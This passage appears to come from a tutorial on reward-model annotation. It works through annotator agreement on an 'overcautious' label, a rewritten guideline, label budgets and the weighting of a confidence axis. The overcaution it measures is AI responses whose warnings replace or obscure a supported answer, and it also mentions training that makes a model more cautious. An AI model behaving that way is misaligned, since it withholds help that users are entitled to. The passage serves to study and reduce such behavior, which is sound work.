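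Before buying nine labels per response, the developer needs to know why Ana and Ben disagree. Ana and Ben each relabel some of the responses two weeks later, and their kappa with their own earlier "overcautious" labels is 0.70. They are fairly consistent, so carelessness isn't the main cause. In interviews, Ana explains that she marks any advice to see a doctor as overcautious, while Ben does so only when the advice replaces an answer.

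Averaging the labels of nine annotators would mix these two readings, and the result would depend on how many of the nine shared Ana's. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't account for this problem, because it treats all disagreement as noise that averages out. The annotators are applying the company's standard, so the developer can settle on one reading first.

The new guideline tells annotators to mark a response as overcautious if its warnings replace or obscure an answer that the evidence supports. Two new annotators apply it to 400 new responses, and kappa for "overcautious" is 0.40, so four labels per response would now be enough for a reliability of 0.7. The developer also labels a sample to check that the annotators understand the rule as intended.

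Other findings would have led to different decisions:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Annotators confuse two labels that the reward treats alike | Merge the labels |
| Annotators are consistent but interpret the instructions differently | Rewrite the instructions and test them on new responses |
| Annotators make random errors on difficult responses | Add annotators or label more responses |
| Labels partly follow an irrelevant feature, such as length | Correct for the feature, or reduce the weight of the axis |
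| The labels should represent the public, and the public is divided | Use separate rewards, or keep the axis for evaluation only |
| Annotators can't repeat their own labels even after a rewrite | Drop the axis |

The developer doesn't need four labels for every training response. By the earlier rule that random errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1/κ, 40,000 responses with one label each are worth about 16,000 perfect labels. Using the same 40,000 labels to label 10,000 responses four times each is worth about 7,300. Labeling more responses once is better for training if new responses are easy to generate and the errors are random. The target of 0.7 matters more for a test set, where each response needs a dependable label.

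Random errors aren't a reason to lower the axis's weight either. They already shrink the learned reward gap, so a lower weight would discount the axis twice. The developer might still lower the weight if it suspects that annotators tend to mark long responses as overcautious.

A small trial can settle how much weight the confidence axis gets in the reward. The developer trains three models that differ only in that weight, which is zero, half or full. Trusted annotators then compare the models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose they prefer the half-weight model to the zero-weight model in 56% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 51% to 61%) and show no preference between the full-weight and zero-weight models. The axis should then enter the reward at half weight, despite its kappa of 0.40.

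If neither version had beaten the model with no weight on the axis, the developer should have left the axis out of the reward but kept its labels. A test set of 400 responses with four labels each would still show whether training on the other axes was making the model more cautious.
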